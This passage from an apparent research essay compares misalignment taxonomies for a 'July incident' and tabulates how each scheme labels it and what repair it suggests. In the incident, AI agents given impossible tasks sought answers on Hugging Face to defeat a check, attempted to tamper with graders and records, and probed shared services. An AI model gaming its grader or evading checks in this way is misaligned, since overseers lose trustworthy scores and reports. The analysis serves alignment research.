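In a review written about a year later, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping and said it had helped her understand the concepts. The parts she had struggled to match were usually the ones that had confused her most. But few people had discussed or challenged the mapping, and she concluded that connecting such maps was "less valuable than I thought". The July case gives a stronger reason for caution than this low interest, which doesn't show that the mapping is wrong. Someone who translated a label through the mapping could choose the wrong repair.

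### The incident under each scheme

Most of the repairs in the table below can be combined, but the schemes disagree on two points.

The classification affects what developers do with impossible tasks. Under Dharna and colleagues' division, the environment is faulty, and the natural repair is to remove such tasks. If the fault is in what the agents learned, developers might keep some of these tasks in training so that agents learn to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it also tries to fix faulty training tasks. The two policies are compatible only if developers know which tasks are impossible, because an unnoticed one may still reward an agent for cheating.

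The other disagreement is about scoring. Under Pan and colleagues' scheme, the flag is a poor measure of skill, and the fix would be to check how the agent obtained it. That would make the test more accurate, but the agents already thought such a check existed, and they went to Hugging Face because they were trying to defeat it. Under the excessive pursuit label, the fix would be to give credit for an honest report that a task can't be done.

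| Scheme | Criterion | Label for the incident | Suggested repair | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, design and revealed specification | Which versions of the objective differ? | Mainly emergent, since the instructions ruled the behaviour out | Train agents to keep to their instructions when stuck | – |
| Outer and inner misalignment | Would the training reward favour the behaviour? | Outer for probing, both for communication, unknown for the attack | Correct the rewards; train on more situations, including impossible tasks | **Impossible tasks: keep some** |
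| *A misalignment taxonomy* | Why did the misalignment arise? | Volition-based, because graders rewarded forbidden solutions; perhaps capabilities-based | Grade how agents do a task as well as the result | – |
| Pan and colleagues | How does the score misstate the goal? | Ontological error in the test's scorer | Check how the agent obtained the flag | **Scoring: add a stricter check** |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | How do measure and goal come apart? | Causal in intention; the score did not rise | Keep agents from influencing records and grading | – |
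| Krakovna and Kumar | Between which levels did the error enter? | Design to implementation for tampering; implementation to revealed for learned habits | Secure the running system and retrain the agents | – |
| Everitt and colleagues | Did the agent alter the grader or its inputs? | Attempted tampering with both | Put the grader and its records out of reach | – |
| Wang and colleagues | What did the agent exploit? | Environment level | Isolate the sandboxes and monitor shared services | – |
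| Dharna and colleagues | Is the reward or the environment flawed? | Flawed environment | Close the shared channel and remove impossible tasks | **Impossible tasks: remove** |
| Thaman | What did the actions do to the grading process? | Tampering first, with leakage as a second label | Restrict access to files and run the grader elsewhere | – |
| Behavioral selection model | Which motives would training strengthen? | Probably a kludge | Stop reinforcing the separate habits, then test for each | – |
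| Three test questions | What would the designers have accepted? | Excessive pursuit; wrong method where an honest solution existed; wrong target where agents adopted the group's aim | Give credit for stopping, and train agents to reject unauthorized goals | **Scoring: reward an honest stop** |
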